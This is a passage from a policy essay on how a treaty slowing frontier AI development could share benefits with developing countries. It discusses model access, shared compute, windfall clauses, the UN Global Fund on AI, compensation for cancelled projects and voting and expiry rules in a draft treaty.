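The AI version would be fairer than the nuclear one in one important respect, because the United States and China would have to stop at the same threshold as everyone else. But they would keep what they had already built. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their threshold in mid-2025. Anyone can use the openly released ones, but the owners of the others could still decide who may use them and at what price. A better Article IV for AI would state which models members can use, at what price and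 by what date. It could also include the ozone treaty's protection for countries that cannot comply because the promised help was inadequate.

### What countries could share, and what would spread with it

Supporters of benefit sharing want countries that do not build frontier AI to have a share of its use, income or know-how. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this deliberate sharing from benefits that spread through the market. The fullest survey is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. It points out that rich countries could persuade more states to join an agreement by making access conditional on following safety rules, but warns that a powerful country could also use control over access to extract unrelated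 concessions.

Lewis Ho and colleagues had earlier described a body that could do the sharing in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Their Frontier AI Collaborative would use money from member states and development programmes to buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom companies serve badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, went further and proposed a single international laboratory, the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, whose members would share the benefits. States that would otherwise have no part in developing the technology would gain some influence over it. But the laboratory would select its scientists partly through security checks to prevent misuse, so the countries that leading powers trusted least would probably have the fewest people inside it.

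That risk makes sharing AI harder than sharing refrigerator technology. An Indian company that learned to make a safer coolant could not use the knowledge to destroy the ozone layer faster. Someone who learns how to train a powerful model safely also learns much of what they need to train a dangerous one. The options differ a great deal in this respect:

| What countries share | What the recipient can do with it | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Does it help someone build a dangerous model? |
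|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Run services on it | Yes, at once | A little, through training on its answers |
| A model's parameters | Run and adapt it independently | No | Yes, if the model is already powerful |
| Time on shared chips | Train its own models | Yes | Yes, unless someone checks the work |
| Training methods and expertise | Build models independently | No | Yes, the most |
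| Income | Spend it on anything | Only future payments | Very little |

The safest ways to share access also leave the recipient most dependent. A Kenyan hospital that uses an American model over the internet can lose it overnight if the company raises the price or Washington changes its export rules. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by the think tank RAND, which found that American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, so this risk already exists in many countries. Cheap access would answer the complaint that a slowdown deprives people of useful AI, but it would not satisfy someone who, like List, wants the country to be able to produce the technology itself.

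Shared computing power is the most promising compromise. The MIRI draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. A regional data centre open to universities and companies from several countries could meet that requirement from the start. Its users could train models below the training limit, and inspectors would check everyone's compliance in the same way. The centre would need cheap electricity, a good internet connection and a long-term guarantee of replacement chips.

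Benefit sharing may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so an agreement that promised only access would often offer what companies already sell. The gain would come from lower prices, better service in local languages and protection against suddenly losing access.

### A share of the profits

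The best-known proposal for sharing income is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford set out in 2020. A company promises that if its profits become enormous, it will give away a rising share of them. Because the promise costs almost nothing at first, a company might sign it while nobody knows which company will earn such profits.

One schedule that they used as an illustration depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of it, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above that. If gross world product is 120 trillion dollars, the payments are:

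| Company's yearly profit | Payment |
|---|---|
| 100 billion dollars | 0 |
| 200 billion | 0.8 billion |
| 1 trillion | 8.8 billion |
| 2 trillion | 171 billion |

A windfall clause would address the fear that a few companies will capture most of the wealth from advanced AI. But it suits a slowdown badly, because a slowdown postpones the profits that trigger the payments, and countries would receive the least while the slowdown was in force. A levy on current revenue would fit better. Under a 1 per cent levy, a company with annual revenue of 70 billion dollars would pay 700 million dollars a year, whether or not it made a profit.

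Promised compensation might also go unpaid. No leading AI company seems to have adopted a windfall clause, and OpenAI's experience suggests that early promises can change. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns and said that anything above the cap would go to the charity that controlled it. In its 2025 restructuring it replaced this arrangement with a stake of about 26 per cent for the charity. The stake may turn out to be worth more, but the company could change the arrangement once the sums became large, with the approval of two American states and without consulting any foreign beneficiary. A treaty would be harder to rewrite than a company's charter, though the climate talks suggest that governments would resist fixed shares once the amounts were large.

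### The Global Fund on AI

The UN's proposed Global Fund on AI is modest by comparison. A UN advisory body recommended a fund in 2024, and António Guterres, the secretary-general, set a target of 3 billion dollars in a February 2026 speech. He said this was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. The money would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries.

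UN (2025), a report by Guterres on voluntary financing, sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to the handful that develop frontier models. A fund of 1 to 3 billion dollars would help a group of countries in the lowest tier reach the next in two to four years. They would get some computing power and trained staff, usable data, existing models to adapt and a national strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy. A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, recipient representatives and others would guide the spending, though the report does not specify how many seats each group would have.

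The report lists several ways to raise money, all voluntary:

- Technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising 1 billion dollars a year would require 10 trillion dollars of transactions at the lower rate, or 2 trillion at the higher.
- Governments could make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and the fund could sell bonds against them to get the money early. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding in its first five years this way.
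- Creditors could cancel debts if the debtor spent an equivalent amount on AI.

The bonds deserve more attention than the others because they directly address the complaint that promised money doesn't arrive. Much of the mistrust in the climate talks came from promises that bound no particular donor. With the bonds, the recipient spends the money first and the donors then owe it to bondholders, so a donor that changes its mind harms investors as well as a health ministry abroad.

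The fund was still a proposal when Guterres promised to present recommendations for it soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, and no government seems to have publicly pledged a specific sum. The Gates Foundation, a private donor, has moved faster, committing 1 billion dollars over two years to widening access to AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian report based on the Associated Press. About 400 million each will go to education and health care, and about 100 million each to farming and to data in neglected languages. The total is a third of Guterres's target, but it is separate from the UN fund, and recipient governments have no formal say in how the foundation spends it.

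Three billion dollars is enough for basic capacity but far too little to build frontier models. Spent entirely on H100 chips at the price Scher and colleagues give, it would buy about 96,000, slightly fewer than xAI had at one site in 2024, and leave nothing for buildings or electricity. The fund also would not compensate anyone for a slowdown. It is meant to help countries adopt AI, and it attaches no condition about limits.

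### Paying a country to stop

Compensation in the strict sense would pay a country's extra cost of complying, as the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund does. For a country without a large training project, that cost is close to zero, apart from reporting and inspections. For India, the cost might be losing a model like Sarvam's.

The computing for the smaller version of that model would be cheap. At the typical training speed of H100 chips, 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations take about 8.3 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly 21 million dollars at 2.50 dollars an hour. If a treaty stopped the project, Sarvam would save that money but lose the finished model and the skills its engineers would have gained, and nobody can measure the value of those in advance. A fund could pay for access to a better model and make up for some of the engineers' lost experience with time on shared chips. It would be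 much harder to replace the independence that the government wanted from the project.

Cash payments for cancelled projects would also invite abuse. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, some factories made more waste gas because burning it had become profitable. Similarly, governments would have a reason to announce frontier models just to be paid for cancelling them. A fund could reduce the problem by paying only for projects that had bought chips and hired staff before negotiations began, but that would reward countries already ahead of their neighbours. A flat payment to every poorer member, regardless of its plans, would be simpler and much harder to manipulate.

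### What civil society groups mean by CBDR

Some groups in developing countries have already asked governments to apply CBDR to AI, but not as compensation for a slowdown. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of civil society groups concerned with digital rights, issued a joint statement in July 2026, before the UN's first dialogue on AI governance. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation that belongs to the alliance, published the text. The networks argue that trade, tax and patent rules transfer wealth from poorer countries to richer ones and weaken poorer countries' ability to build digital infrastructure. Under CBDR, they ask for global commitments to pay for "regenerative, locally-led, AI infrastructures and models in the South".

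The networks therefore use CBDR to ask for help in building AI. As at Rio, they base unequal duties on contribution to damage, but the damage they mean is the exploitation of workers, minerals, land and data, and the concentration of wealth. They do not mention frontier training runs, and their statement predates the American employees' letter on pacing.

Supporters of a slowdown would nevertheless like parts of the statement. The networks want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious risk. They also call for a worldwide moratorium on selling and using AI that seriously threatens human rights, such as spyware, social scoring, remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons. So people in the South are also asking for limits, on uses that could harm them today. An agreement that combined those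 limits with a pause in frontier AI development would be harder to present as a purely Northern project, although China and the United States, whose police forces and armies use some of these systems, would probably resist it.

The networks also want public computing facilities modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with a central hub and research centres that developing countries could use. A low compute threshold could conflict with this request. The facilities could operate comfortably within a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but the MIRI draft would require their researchers to get American and Chinese approval for anything above 10²² operations, which 16 chips can perform in about a week.

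### Votes and expiry dates

The MIRI draft gives most of the power to two countries. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would appoint the head of the technical staff, set policy and adopt the budget by consensus. Its members would also pay for the regular budget, which is a differentiated duty of a kind. They could add other countries to the council, or invite them to join debates without voting. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who builds frontier AI, and that a small council can react quickly.

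Whether the limit continues or expires by default matters as much as the number of council seats. Either council member could veto a change, so once the limit was in force, the United States or China alone could keep it in place for everybody. India would have no vote on whether its own companies could resume. Scher and colleagues do include an automatic expiry for emergency changes. The head of the technical staff could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

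A similar rule could apply to the whole agreement. It could lapse after three years unless a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of the others both voted to renew it, much as the ozone fund's board requires a majority in each group. Developing countries could then refuse to renew if the promised access or money had not arrived. This would address the complaint about delivery better than a pledge could, and make a permanent freeze difficult without their consent. It would also ease suspicion about motives, since a country that wanted to hold its rivals back for good would be unlikely to propose it.

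The NPT had such a date. Its members agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for a stronger review process and new promises on disarmament. By doing so, the non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to bargain. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final text.

Expiry carries serious risks if the danger has not passed, because companies could stockpile chips and prepare training runs for the day the limit ended, and a few governments could threaten to block renewal to win unrelated favours. Letting some countries' duties lapse before others' would be safer. If the leaders failed to provide what they had promised, countries without frontier developers could stop reporting and admitting inspectors after a fixed notice period, while the United States and China remained bound. Like a grace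 period, this would be safe only for countries that are far from the frontier and keep foreign training runs out.

Miotti and Wasil proposed that all members meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold, which would give smaller countries a regular say. For now, these countries have only the UN's dialogue on AI governance, which has no power to set a threshold. Countries attend it on formally equal terms, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out. Its next chairs will try to reach common understandings in 2027, but its broad membership makes it difficult to agree on anything specific.
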